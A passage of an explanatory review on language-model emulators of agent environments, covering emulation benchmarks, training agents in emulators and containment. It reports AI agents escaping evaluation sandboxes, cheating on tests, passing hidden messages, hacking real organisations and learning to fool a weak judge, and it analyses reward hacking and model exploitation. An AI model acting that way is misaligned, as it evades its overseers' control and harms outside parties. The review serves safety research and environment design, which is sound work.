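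These scores are harder to apply to emulators that work from the transcript, which never write a list of changes. If such an emulator misses the log entry when the agent returns the equipment, it may still produce the entry when the agent opens the log, because the return is in the transcript. Some of the errors in this test would therefore never appear in practice. But these emulators usually have neither the code nor the full state, so they probably make errors that this test can't reveal.

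### Newer models and longer histories

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested emulation from a transcript with 20 newer models. The general-purpose models ran at a high reasoning setting. Each of the 1,632 tasks has a session history and one more action, and a fixed program supplies the right answer. The tasks come from code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and customer dialogues. Automatic checks removed tasks whose answers depend on facts missing from the history, so unknowable timestamps should not be a problem.

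GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.57%, far ahead of Grok 4.6 with 28.13%. There were 631 tasks that no model solved. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld got 14.46%, although it had scored 56.39 on AgentWorldBench, within about two points of GPT-5.4. This may be because AgentWorldBench gives a lot of credit to replies that look right, or because these tasks are very different from the sessions Qwen trained it on. Saban and colleagues did not test the model Qwen-AgentWorld was built from, so it's hard to say how much the training helped or hurt.

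The results again depend on how much an action changes. On average, the models solved 43.5% of the tasks in which the action changes nothing, about 27% of those in which it changes only the things it names, and 5.1% of those in which it also affects something it doesn't name. GPT-6 Astra solved 34.3% of this last group, and no other model solved more than 8.4%.

In one test, the emulator has to decide whether a request has enough votes to pass. The weight of each vote depends on a number that earlier actions set or change 49 times over 720 turns, and that never appears in a reply. GPT-6 Astra correctly calculated the number as 89 and allowed the request. Grok 4.6 calculated it as 262 and wrongly denied the request, although it applied every formula correctly from there and its answer was consistent and well formatted.

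The 5.1% is hard to interpret because nearly all the tasks in that group are long artificial audits like this one, and a single wrong value in the answer counts as failure. The low scores could come from the length of the history, the length of the answer or the indirect effects, and the benchmark can't fully separate them. Refusals also lowered some scores. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 tasks, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and solved about 45% of those it answered. The tasks it answered may have been easier than those it refused. Refusals are also a practical problem for anyone using a model as an emulator.

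### Swapping the emulator in under a working agent

An agent may not need a perfect environment to do its job. Sun and colleagues tested this by keeping the agent fixed and changing only the source of its feedback. The agent, a model called MiniMax-M2.1, tried to fix 500 real software bugs. In one condition a container ran its programs, while in the others a language model predicted what they would print and real code still handled the files. In every condition, the project's real tests determined whether each repair was correct.

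| Source of program output | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Real execution | 68.4% |
| Trained emulator, 72 billion parameters | 60.2% |
| GLM-4.7 with a prompt | 59.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 with a prompt | 56.2% |
| Trained emulator, 32 billion parameters | 55.2% |

With the best emulator, the agent fixed 41 fewer bugs out of 500. This is a meaningful loss, but much smaller than one might expect from the scores for predicting states. Some of the emulated output was very good, and in one example from the Django web framework it matched the real output almost line by line, including the error message.

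The real files probably matter at least as much, because a wrong test result can mislead the agent into a bad edit without corrupting the state.

The emulators' prompt also included the correct repair, which wouldn't be available for an unsolved problem. The emulators may therefore write error messages that point towards the repair. The comparison also lacks an agent that never runs code. A good agent can fix some bugs just by reading the source, so the 60.2% doesn't show how much the emulated output contributed.

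### Twenty changes in a row

AgentWorldBench, EnvSimBench and GlobeBench start each prediction from a true history or a true state, so a mistake in one prediction can't affect the next, although it would in an actual session.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an emulator gets each state change right with probability 0.95 and that its errors are independent. The chance that the state is still completely correct after 20 changes is

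0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so about 36% of runs would still be correct and 64% would contain at least one error. At 99% accuracy per change, 82% of runs would be correct. To keep 90% of them correct, the emulator would need an accuracy of about 99.5%. At 23%, the best result on state-changing calls in Liu and colleagues' main test, only about one run in eighty would get through three changes.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely in a real emulator. Some environments are easier to emulate than others, which raises the share of runs that stay correct. If half of all runs take place in environments where the accuracy is 99% and half where it is 91%, the average is still 95%, but about 48% of runs stay correct. Long histories may lower that share. In GlobeBench, average success is 42.3% when the deciding event is at most 40 turns back and 11.4% when it is further back,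 although much of that difference comes from the kinds of task involved.

Most agents also don't need a completely correct state. A missing log entry won't affect an agent that never opens the log, and a later action may overwrite a wrong value.

Even if each change looks right, the sequence may not make sense. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a story in instalments and had them update a simulated world to match it. A program stored the state, so the models couldn't forget it. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 0.75 out of 1 for including the required events and objects, but 0.57 for getting the causes, order and timing of events right. For example, a guard might open a gate with a card that nobody had given the guard.

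*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* has the clearest evidence about whole runs. An agent succeeded in 93% of 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about moving household objects. It succeeded in 97% of the same tasks in an emulator that was just a language model with a prompt. Only 3% of those emulated runs succeeded when their actions were replayed in the real game.

In one run, the agent tried to place a tissue box with the command `put`, which the real game doesn't support and would have ignored. The emulator reported that the box was in place, and its outputs stayed consistent with that for the rest of the run. The agent therefore appeared to finish the task, although in the real game it would still have been holding the box.

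The 3% probably overstates the emulator's faults. A replay repeats the recorded actions in the real game without letting the agent react, so one unsupported command that the emulator accepted could ruin many runs in the same way. An agent playing the real game would have noticed that nothing happened and tried `move` instead. In a second game, about science experiments, the agent succeeded in 92.5% of emulated runs, and 45% of the runs worked when replayed.

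## What agents learn inside emulated environments

An agent trains in an emulator much as it would on a real computer, but the emulator writes the replies, and a judge (usually another call to a language model) often decides whether each attempt succeeded. Training changes the agent after each round of attempts but usually leaves the emulator unchanged.

A rising score during training doesn't show that the agent is improving at the real task, because the agent may only be learning what the emulator accepts. In the household game from *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, for example, most of the emulated successes failed when replayed. A better measure is the trained agent's performance in an executable environment. To find out whether the emulator was a good substitute, researchers also have to train a second copy of the agent in the real environment, with the same tasks, amount of practice and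 reward. Few do this, partly because people build emulators to avoid needing the real environment.

### Learning from transcripts

An agent can learn from an emulator without acting in it. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, a stronger agent does the tasks, and training makes a weaker agent more likely to produce the same actions. Imitation accounts for most of the large gains in the studies that use both methods.

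In SWE-World, Sun and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which fixed 6.2% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. After imitating stronger agents that had worked in the emulator, it fixed 52.0%. Reinforcement learning in the emulator raised this to 55.0%, although another run collapsed when the agent learned to fool a weaker judge. The final tests ran in real containers. Imitation provided about 46 of the 49 points gained, but some of that may be due to different agent software (the program that gives a model its tools and passes it the replies), which was used for the run that scored 6.2%.

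Sun and colleagues also had the same expert agents produce 5,700 transcripts in real containers and 5,700 in the emulator, using the same prompts, and trained one copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on emulated transcripts fixed 52.2% of the 500 bugs and the copy trained on real ones fixed 51.4%, a difference of four bugs, so the two sources were about equally good. Adding 3,600 real transcripts to the emulated set raised the result to 53.8%, but that model also had more data.

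The emulator's mistakes probably do little harm here because the agent learns to reproduce only the expert's reasoning and actions, not the emulated replies in the transcript. If the emulator wrongly reports that a test failed, rereading the code is still a sensible response to imitate. SWE-World also uses real code to handle files and gives the emulator the correct repair, so the result might not hold for an emulator without this help.

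Simia also does without the expert agent. GPT-5 or o4-mini writes an entire conversation in one go, including the customer's messages, the agent's tool calls and the tools' replies. Ordinary code then repairs broken JSON and discards conversations that use tools not on the list. Li and colleagues expanded about 5,000 existing customer-service conversations into 90,000 this way and trained several models on them. They then trained two of the models for another 64 steps with reinforcement learning, using o4-mini as both emulator and judge. They tested the models on τ²-bench, where the tools are real code working on a database and a user simulator plays the customer.

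| Agent and tasks | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 16.0% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 31.6% | 51.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, airline | 18.0% | 39.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retail | 11.4% | 40.9% | 44.0% |

On these tasks, imitation added 20 to 31 points to Simia's results and reinforcement learning added 1 to 3. This is mainly evidence that a strong model can write good training examples. It is much weaker evidence that practising in an emulator helps an agent, and there was no run with practice in the real environment for comparison.

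Li and colleagues also compared training on synthetic transcripts with training on the same number from real environments. Agents trained on either kind did about equally well on office tasks and on AgentBench, a mixed set of computer and web tasks, but those trained on synthetic transcripts did better on τ²-bench. The comparison matched the number of transcripts but not their quality. In a separate test with 15,000 synthetic transcripts, an agent scored 40.2% on retail tasks when GPT-5 had written them and 28.7% when o4-mini had. The advantage on τ²-bench could therefore come from using a better model to write the transcripts rather than from the emulated environment.

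### Practising in the emulator

In reinforcement learning the agent makes its own attempts, so it can run into the emulator's mistakes and learn from them. Li and colleagues compared emulated and real practice on OfficeBench, whose tasks use applications such as Word, Excel, a calendar and email. They first trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent to imitate synthetic transcripts. One copy then practised for 64 steps on tasks that each used one application, while o4-mini wrote the applications' replies and judged the attempts. Another copy practised in the real environment. The test tasks require two or three applications.

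| | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| After practice in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| After practice in the emulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The emulator came out slightly ahead. The paper's percentages fit a test with 51 two-application tasks and 55 three-application tasks, so the lead is about two tasks in the first group and three in the second. Another pair of runs could easily reverse it. Li and colleagues also don't explain how they scored attempts in the real run, so the reward may have differed as well as the environment. Although the comparison is only partly matched, it suggests that an emulator can replace the real applications for a short period of training without an obvious loss.

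CM2, the system with more than 5,000 emulated tools, provides better evidence that agents learn from practice in an emulator. Zhang and colleagues started with an agent that had already imitated 8,000 conversations. They trained one copy to imitate another 8,000, while a second copy practised the tasks from those same conversations with emulated tools and a judge.

| Benchmark | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
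|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, average | 18.6 | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| BFCL, multi-turn tool use | 19.4 | 26.8 | 36.5 |
| BFCL, web search | 14.0 | 13.5 | 27.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 56.2 | 55.3 | 68.2 |

The two copies had the same data but not the same amount of computation, since the reinforcement learning took 64 GPUs for 680 hours. An agent that practises also sees the results of its own mistakes, which the recorded conversations don't contain. The gain may be larger than in Simia because this agent had more left to learn, as Simia's agent had already imitated 90,000 conversations much like the test. Nobody can repeat this experiment in real environments, because the conversations were synthetic and most of the tools never existed.

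The emulator doesn't have to be stronger than the agent. In *Democratizing Tool Learning*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B, a free model that runs on a single server, to invent the tasks, play the user, write the tools' replies and judge the result. When the agent was also Qwen3-8B, its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 39.9% to 46.4%. The other five scores rose by less than three points each. On τ²-bench, the gains appear to amount to solving one more airline task, three more retail tasks and two more telecom tasks.

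Another agent, the raw Qwen3-8B-Base, improved from 8% to 84% on simple single calls, probably because it learned the format for calling tools. The smaller Qwen3-4B got slightly worse on one benchmark and stayed the same on another. Tang and colleagues also compare their method with EnvScaler, which trains agents in coded environments. The 8-billion-parameter agent did worse on multi-turn tasks with EnvScaler (44.5%), but the 4-billion-parameter one did better (38.8% against 35.6%). The tasks and training times differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using emulation instead of code.

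Their rerun of Simia's reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B is more worrying. The agent's airline score rose from 24% to 38%, but its retail score fell from 43% to 35%, its telecom score from 16% to 4%, and its multi-turn BFCL score from 40% to 2%. A rival team may not have run the method at its best, and narrow training in a real environment might do similar damage. Still, Li and colleagues tested their customer-service agents only on airline and retail tasks, so they would have missed the telecom and BFCL losses.

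### Emulated and real practice on three benchmarks

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains the widest direct comparison and presents a system called DreamGym. Its emulator is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on recorded sessions. It works with simplified text, such as a list of products and buttons instead of a web page's code. The emulator looks up similar past steps and reasons about the consequences of an action before predicting the result, and it also assigns the reward.

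The benchmarks are WebShop, a simulated online shop; ALFWorld, a household game; and WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. Each agent practised either in the real benchmark or in the emulator, and some of those that used the emulator then practised a little in the real benchmark. The table shows success rates averaged over three agents and two training algorithms.

| Practice | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
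|---|---|---|---|
| Real, 80,000 actions | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| Emulated only | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| Emulated, then 5,000 real actions | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

Emulated practice alone did worse than real practice for every combination of agent and algorithm on ALFWorld, and for four of six on WebShop. It always did better on WebArena, but the real practice there was poor. Chen and colleagues could run only four sessions at once, had to restart the servers by hand, and kept some attempts that the benchmark had scored wrongly. They write that the emulated agents' success rate on WebArena was above 30%, but their results table lists 9.1 to 14.5%.

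The comparison also doesn't control for information. Chen and colleagues list emulated practice as using no real data. The agent itself used none, but the emulator learned from 3,600 real sessions for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena, many of them successful demonstrations. The agents that practised in the real benchmarks started without this data.

The last row is probably the most useful to developers. Emulated training followed by a short period of real practice gave the best average on all three benchmarks. The real practice may correct habits that only worked in the emulator, and it takes only 5,000 actions rather than 80,000.

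Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training in an emulator must improve the agent in the real environment. In words, their bound is

real improvement ≥ estimated gain in the emulator − penalty for changing the policy − 2 × [ε_R ÷ (1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P ÷ (1 − γ)²]

Here ε_R is the emulator's largest error in any reward, and ε_P is its largest error in the probabilities of what happens next. R_max is the highest reward for one step, and γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If the estimated gain exceeds the total subtracted from it, the agent is guaranteed to do better in reality.

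The guarantee is very weak for realistic emulators. Suppose γ is 0.95, the highest reward per step is 1, the rewards are always right, and the transition probabilities are never off by more than 1%. No agent can collect more than 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 in total, and the last term is 15.2, so the agent would have to gain more than three quarters of the maximum before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. The bound also uses the largest error in any state, so one command that the emulator always gets wrong makes ε_P equal to 1 and the bound useless. Chen and colleagues argue that both errors can be very small in practice. But they check their emulator by having GPT-4o grade its transcripts, which doesn't measure either error, so the case for DreamGym depends on the experiments.

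### More tasks

Surprisingly, an emulated environment can train an agent better than the real one. One explanation is that an emulator can supply far more tasks, because it needs only a new description for each one, while in a real environment somebody has to set up each new task and check that it is possible.

DreamGym generates variations on tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. It selects these tasks by the variance of their rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. It is 0 when all attempts succeed or all fail, and peaks at 0.25 when half succeed. This selection method suits Group Relative Policy Optimization, which needs a mix of successes and failures.

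When Chen and colleagues stopped generating new tasks, success fell from 63.9% to 57.3% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. The 13.3% matches their result for a small Llama agent trained in the emulator. That agent scored 7.3% after practice in the real environment with the same algorithm, so in that case removing the new tasks eliminated the emulator's whole advantage. However, success on WebArena also fell to 7.3% when they removed the emulator's reasoning instead, so the new tasks seem to help only if the emulator's replies are good enough.

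The Qwen team found something similar with OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle email, files and scheduling. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, they expanded a small pool of real sessions into 4,000 emulated environments and trained an agent with 35 billion parameters.

| Emulator used for training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
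| Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The agent hardly improved when the general model was the emulator. The experiment didn't include an agent trained in 4,000 real OpenClaw environments, so it compares the emulators only with each other and can't show whether either trains agents as well as real environments do.

### Harder conditions on request

An emulator can also create difficulties that rarely occur naturally. For agents that use tools through MCP servers, the Qwen team wrote instructions telling the emulator to return occasional API errors, split results over several pages, leave out intermediate results and complete some batch operations only partly. They compared training with and without these instructions.

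| | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Plain emulation | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Emulation with added instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

Plain emulation achieved very little, even with a model trained specifically for the job. The added instructions helped much more, although MCPMark's tasks for GitHub and for Playwright, a browser-automation tool, didn't improve at all. The instructions made the emulator more difficult, but also better informed, because they specified the format of the replies and the final state that a successful attempt should reach. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the failure of plain emulation to replies without enough grounding, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better information from that of greater difficulty.

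Tang and colleagues have better evidence on difficulty, and it supports raising difficulty gradually. Their system makes tasks harder when the agent's average reward is high and easier when it is low, by changing settings such as the number of tools and how vague the user is. The agent's multi-turn score was 46.4% with this system and 41.5% when every setting was at its hardest level from the start. When only the number of tools was fixed at its hardest level, the score was 27.4%, below the 39.9% the agent had before any training.

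For web search, the Qwen team built 1,000 fictional settings, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows, such as a ranking of smartphone sales in 2029. The agent can't answer questions about these settings from memory, so it has to search, and it is less likely to mistake an invented fact for a real one. The team also told the emulator to keep complete answers out of the search summaries, so the agent would have to open the pages.

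They then tested the agent on WideSearch, where it had to fill in tables with information from the real web. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the correct entries that it found with the share of its own entries that were correct, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. A copy of the same model that had practised with a live search engine reached 45.6 within the first 60 training steps, the period the team compared. This isn't a matched comparison. A live search engine can't answer questions about fictional worlds, so the training questions must have differed, and the search summaries also worked differently.

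Both agents cut their searches from about 5 per task to 3.5. The agent trained in the emulator learned from the altered summaries to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4 per task, while the one trained on the live web went from 2.5 to 1.5. Real summaries often contain the answer, so opening fewer pages was reasonable to learn there. The extra reading probably helped on WideSearch, where the tables have to be complete, but it would mostly waste time on a quick factual question.

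Practice may also explain less of the rise on WideSearch than it seems to. The Qwen team trained the same starting model only to predict environments' replies, without making any tool calls or searches. Its score rose from 33.4 to 46.2, about the same as the other copy reached by practising on the live web.

### Error messages that explain

Li and colleagues offer another explanation for Simia's lead on OfficeBench, which is that the emulator gives more informative feedback. When an agent tries to add a calendar event that doesn't fit, the real environment returns a short, fixed failure message. In their example, the emulator instead returned a message explaining that the event overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent moved the event and eventually earned the reward. The emulator could provide this detail because its prompt included the task's test data and an instruction to write an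 observation "explaining success or failure".

This could speed up learning considerably, because an agent would learn nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Suppose the agent solves a task in 2% of attempts with the short message and in 10% with the explanation. In a group of 16 attempts, the number used in Simia, the chance of at least one success rises from 28% to 81%.

The explanation is plausible, but only one example supports it. Retraining the agent with an emulator that returns OfficeBench's own short messages would test it directly. Li and colleagues don't report such a run, so we can't tell how much of the difference, if any, came from the hints.

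The hints are also unrealistic. The real system doesn't give them, so by the usual standard for emulators, a reply about the lunch break is an error, even if it helps the agent learn. The agent later did well in the real OfficeBench, where it got no hints, so it hadn't become completely dependent on them. But this kind of practice rewards an agent for trying something and waiting to be told what was wrong, when it could have checked the calendar first. That habit does little harm with a calendar, but it could do much more with software that simply carries out the wrong action.

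## Does emulation make the environment closed again?

Emulation restores containment, one half of a closed environment, with almost no extra work, because the agent's commands never run. The other half, fixed rules, is harder to restore because nobody can look up in advance what an emulator will do.

### A command that never runs

If an agent in an emulated shell types a command to download a file, the language model only writes what the download would have printed, and no program opens a network connection. The same happens if the agent types a command to break into a bank's computers.

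This has mattered more since 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems from executable test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what is probably the most serious case. In July, the company was running cybersecurity evaluations in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that execute the agent's commands. The sandboxes were meant to have no internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software, and agents used it to get onto the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

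The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident came from those 198. Agents had first reached the internet in May, while OpenAI was training new research models. Over one training run, attempts to probe the infrastructure became more common, and OpenAI found that the training had reinforced them. An agent can therefore learn to look for holes if it is trained in an executable environment that has one.

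Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 evaluation runs and reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, so they didn't need to break out. In one incident, a fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident and a wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no others as severe. OpenAI reports a similar accident, in which a model attacked a real website because the site shared a name with a fictional target.

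An emulator would have made the shared names harmless. It has only the name as text, so it would have generated a fictional website instead of connecting to whoever owns the name, as a real network does.

These evaluations could hardly have used an emulator, though, because they measure whether a model can find flaws in software, and an emulated program has no code to contain them. The emulator would let an attack succeed or fail depending on what seemed plausible, so the result would reveal little about the attacker's skill. Emulation is therefore a poor substitute for real software in the tests where containment matters most.

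Emulation is a better fit for ordinary office and web tasks, where agents also take unwanted actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, although the effects were minimal. In an emulator, the form would not have reached a real website.

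### A saved copy of the web

The companies have mostly responded by cutting off internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the company's new offline environments. Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now search and browse a cached copy of the web during training. Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations on 9 October.

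A cached copy of the web is closer to a closed environment than an emulator is. Every page is a file that someone can read before training starts, and the agent gets the same page each time. But the cache contains only what someone saved. If an agent submits a booking form, the cache has no page for the result, whereas an emulator can make one up.

The cache also doesn't remove the need for sandboxes, because the agent's commands still run. OpenAI had teams of its strongest agents attack the new setup, and some escaped from their virtual machines or passed signals between supposedly isolated machines. The company fixed the flaws the agents exposed and said they had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss. But it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about, and Constantin adds that full isolation isn't yet possible because the tests need some outside links. An emulated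 shell has no virtual machine to escape from, which is an advantage as agents get better at escaping.

### When text turns back into action

Containment depends on the emulator having no real tools. A developer might give it a live search engine to make the web pages it simulates more accurate. When the agent asks for a page, the emulator may send a real query containing words that the agent chose. The agent can then affect the outside world through the emulator, even though its own tools are all simulated.

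It also requires that nothing executes what either model writes. Sun and colleagues' SWE-World runs file commands in a real sandbox, so containment of those commands is only as good as the sandbox. LangChain's emulator lets developers choose which tools to emulate, so they can easily leave a gap. If a developer emulates `send_email` but gives the agent a real shell with network access, the agent can still send real email from the shell. And if someone copies a script out of an emulated session and runs it on a laptop, its effects there are real.

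Even software that only passes text could have a flaw. After the July incident, OpenAI extended its stronger isolation to software that an attacker could compromise through the model outputs it processes. In an emulator, that software is the program that reads the agent's JSON and builds the prompt. It is much smaller than an operating system, so it has fewer places for a flaw, but it often has network access because the emulator may run on another company's servers.

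Information can also pass between attempts. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they left each other messages in the software-installation service. If an emulator starts every attempt with an empty transcript, agents have nowhere to leave such messages. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* gives up some of this separation by sharing a list of past calls and replies across attempts at the same task. An agent could put a note in a call, and the emulator could repeat it to another agent, though this is only a guess. Developers could prevent this by giving each attempt its own list, but the replies would then be less consistent.

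Emulation also contains an agent only during the session, and the trained agent is later used on real computers. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026. Agents trained mostly in emulators might make this mistake more often, because nothing they did there harmed anyone. This is speculation, and Anthropic doesn't attribute the incident to emulated training.

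### Rules that nobody wrote

In a real shell, `rm -r old_reports` and `rm -r ./old_reports` delete the same folder because the same programmed rules for reading file paths apply however a path is spelled. An emulator receives the two commands as different strings of tokens. It will usually treat them alike because it learned from text in which they had the same effect, but this isn't guaranteed. Text that a real shell ignores, such as a comment after the command, may also change the emulator's reply.

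An emulator's rules are the replies it would give to every possible prompt, and there are too many to list. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the number of possible 128,000-token prompts has more than 660,000 digits.

A real shell also accepts an enormous number of inputs, so the number alone isn't a fair objection to an emulator. But the shell's behaviour comes from code that people can read one piece at a time. To find out what happens when someone deletes a protected folder, a programmer can look up the permission check, which works the same way for every folder. An emulator's weights are finite too, but nobody can find the permission check in them or confirm that there is one.

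Developers can write rules in the emulator's prompt, where anyone can read them. These rules make the emulator more accurate in many cases, but it may still fail to follow them on any given call. When Liu and colleagues put each tool's source code in the prompt, the leading models still got at most 23% of state-changing calls right.

Randomness adds to the problem because the odds of a given reply aren't known in advance, unlike the odds of a dice roll in backgammon. A developer can only estimate a reply's odds by running the same prompt many times, and the estimate applies only to that prompt.

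### Fixed weights and zero temperature

One could reply that the rules are fixed after all. Training usually doesn't change the emulator's weights, and at a temperature of zero the same prompt gives the same reply, so the weights determine the reply to every possible prompt before the agent does anything.

This is mostly right, and useful: a developer can, for example, replay a failed session to see what went wrong. In practice, the same prompt can occasionally get different replies because of small rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic, but careful engineering can probably deal with that.

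Zero temperature, however, fixes the reply only to a whole prompt. The prompt usually contains the session so far, so two attempts are guaranteed the same reply to a command only if everything before it was also the same. Suppose one agent lists a folder once before deleting it, and another lists it twice. On a real disk the extra listing makes no difference. In an emulator the two prompts differ from then on, and one agent may get a permission error that the other doesn't. Sessions often differ like this in reinforcement learning because it needs agents to try different things.

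The emulator's rules also still can't be inspected, because the only way to learn what it will do is to try it. Suppose one call in 10,000 gets a reply that wrongly reports success. A tester who checks 1,000 calls has about a 10% chance of seeing one. A training run with 1,000 tasks, 16 attempts per task and 10 calls per attempt makes 160,000 calls, so the agent would get about 16 such replies. If those replies lead to higher rewards, training makes the agent more likely to repeat the calls that produced them, and it soon gets false reports of success far more often than the tester did.

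Setting the temperature to zero may even make this worse, because an agent can exploit a mistake more reliably if the emulator makes it every time. In Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment, the gap between the agent's scores in the imitation and in the real game was largest when the imitation was least random, although exploitation explains only part of that gap.

Readable rules alone wouldn't prevent exploitation either, because a coded environment can contain the same mistakes. Chess avoids the problem because training uses the same rules as the real game. Any other training environment is a copy that may be wrong somewhere, and the mistakes that matter for the agent are those that change which behaviour earns the most reward.

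### Two environments, two winners

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, gives a precise answer for idealised environments. It compares how two environments rank the same policies. Suppose a careful agent checks permissions before it deletes anything, while a hasty agent just deletes. The emulator wrongly allows every deletion, and the careful agent sometimes runs out of turns. Their success rates might be:

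| | Real machine | Emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 90% | 95% |
| Hasty agent | 60% | 100% |

The careful agent is better on the real machine and the hasty one is better in the emulator. A pair like this is what makes the emulator exploitable. In symbols, let T be the real transitions, T′ the emulator's transitions, and J the average total reward of a policy, with later rewards counting for less. The two environments are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

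J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

The reward function is the same on both sides, so a perfect reward doesn't prevent this. The definition also depends only on how the agents rank. An emulator that overstated every agent's success rate by 20 points would still rank them correctly. If two agents were close, an error of one point could be enough to put the wrong one first.

The paper also proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. Whenever errors in the model reverse the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would reverse it on the real machine too. But some reward hacking can't be rewritten as model exploitation. If a designer means to reward one command but accidentally rewards another, regardless of the state, an agent's score depends only on what it types, so no error in the transitions could produce the same reversal.

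### Why a reversal nearly always exists

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning a policy and every policy close enough to it. For example, if that policy skips the permission check 30% of the time, the set also includes policies that skip it 29.9% or 30.1% of the time, and policies with similarly small changes in any other situation. On such a set, two environments are exploitable if their rankings of the policies differ at all, provided neither gives every policy the same score.

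So an imperfect emulator is safe only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does. This happens in one of the paper's examples, a three-state environment whose copy mixes the real transitions with 30% random ones. The noise shrinks the differences between policies without reversing any, so their order stays the same. Real emulators' errors are probably less even. An emulator that mishandles deletions but gets listings right will favour some behaviours over others.

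The proof considers small changes to a policy. Suppose training can strengthen two habits, checking permissions and retrying failed commands. On the real machine, slightly more checking adds 3 points to the agent's score and slightly more retrying adds 1. In the emulator, checking adds 1 point and retrying adds 3. Both environments reward both habits, but if the agent checks slightly more and retries slightly less, its score rises by 2 on the real machine and falls by 2 in the emulator.

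A change like this exists unless both environments favour exactly the same mix of small changes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if they do so throughout the open subset, they rank every policy in the whole set identically. This follows because the score is a ratio of polynomials in the agent's action probabilities, and the values of such a function in a small region determine its values everywhere else.

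The theorem still holds if the set contains only policies whose scores are close to the best possible, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, so the reversals aren't limited to bad or erratic agents that nobody would use. The theorem doesn't cover a finite list of policies, a case that the paper leaves mostly open. A developer choosing between five finished agents has such a list, and can test all five on a real machine.

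### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also asks when large ones become possible. It counts a reversal only if each environment prefers its own favourite by more than some tolerance ε. The answer is a safe horizon:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] ÷ 2

Here δ is the worst-case model error. It is the largest difference, across all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two environments give to the same set of next states. If a deletion works 90% of the time on the real machine and always works in the emulator, the error for that action is 0.1. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1.

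The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ again sets the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps. If the horizon is no longer than H, no set of policies can produce a reversal larger than ε.

With a tolerated reversal of 1, equal to the highest reward for a single step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Worst-case error | Safe horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.1 | about 4.2 steps |
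| 1 (one tool call that is always wrong) | 2 steps |

The first row is easy to check with the paper's example showing that the limit can't be improved. A session earns 1 per step until something wrecks it, and nothing afterwards. On the real machine, command A is safe and command B wrecks the session 1% of the time. The emulator reverses these risks. At a horizon of 11, an agent that always uses A scores 11 on the real machine and 10 in the emulator, while an agent that always uses B scores 10 on the real machine and 11 in the emulator. The better agent in each environment leads by 1, and the lead would be larger at any longer horizon.

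These are strict requirements. A 40-step horizon would need a worst-case error below about 0.07%. Because of the square root, doubling the horizon requires cutting the error to roughly a quarter.

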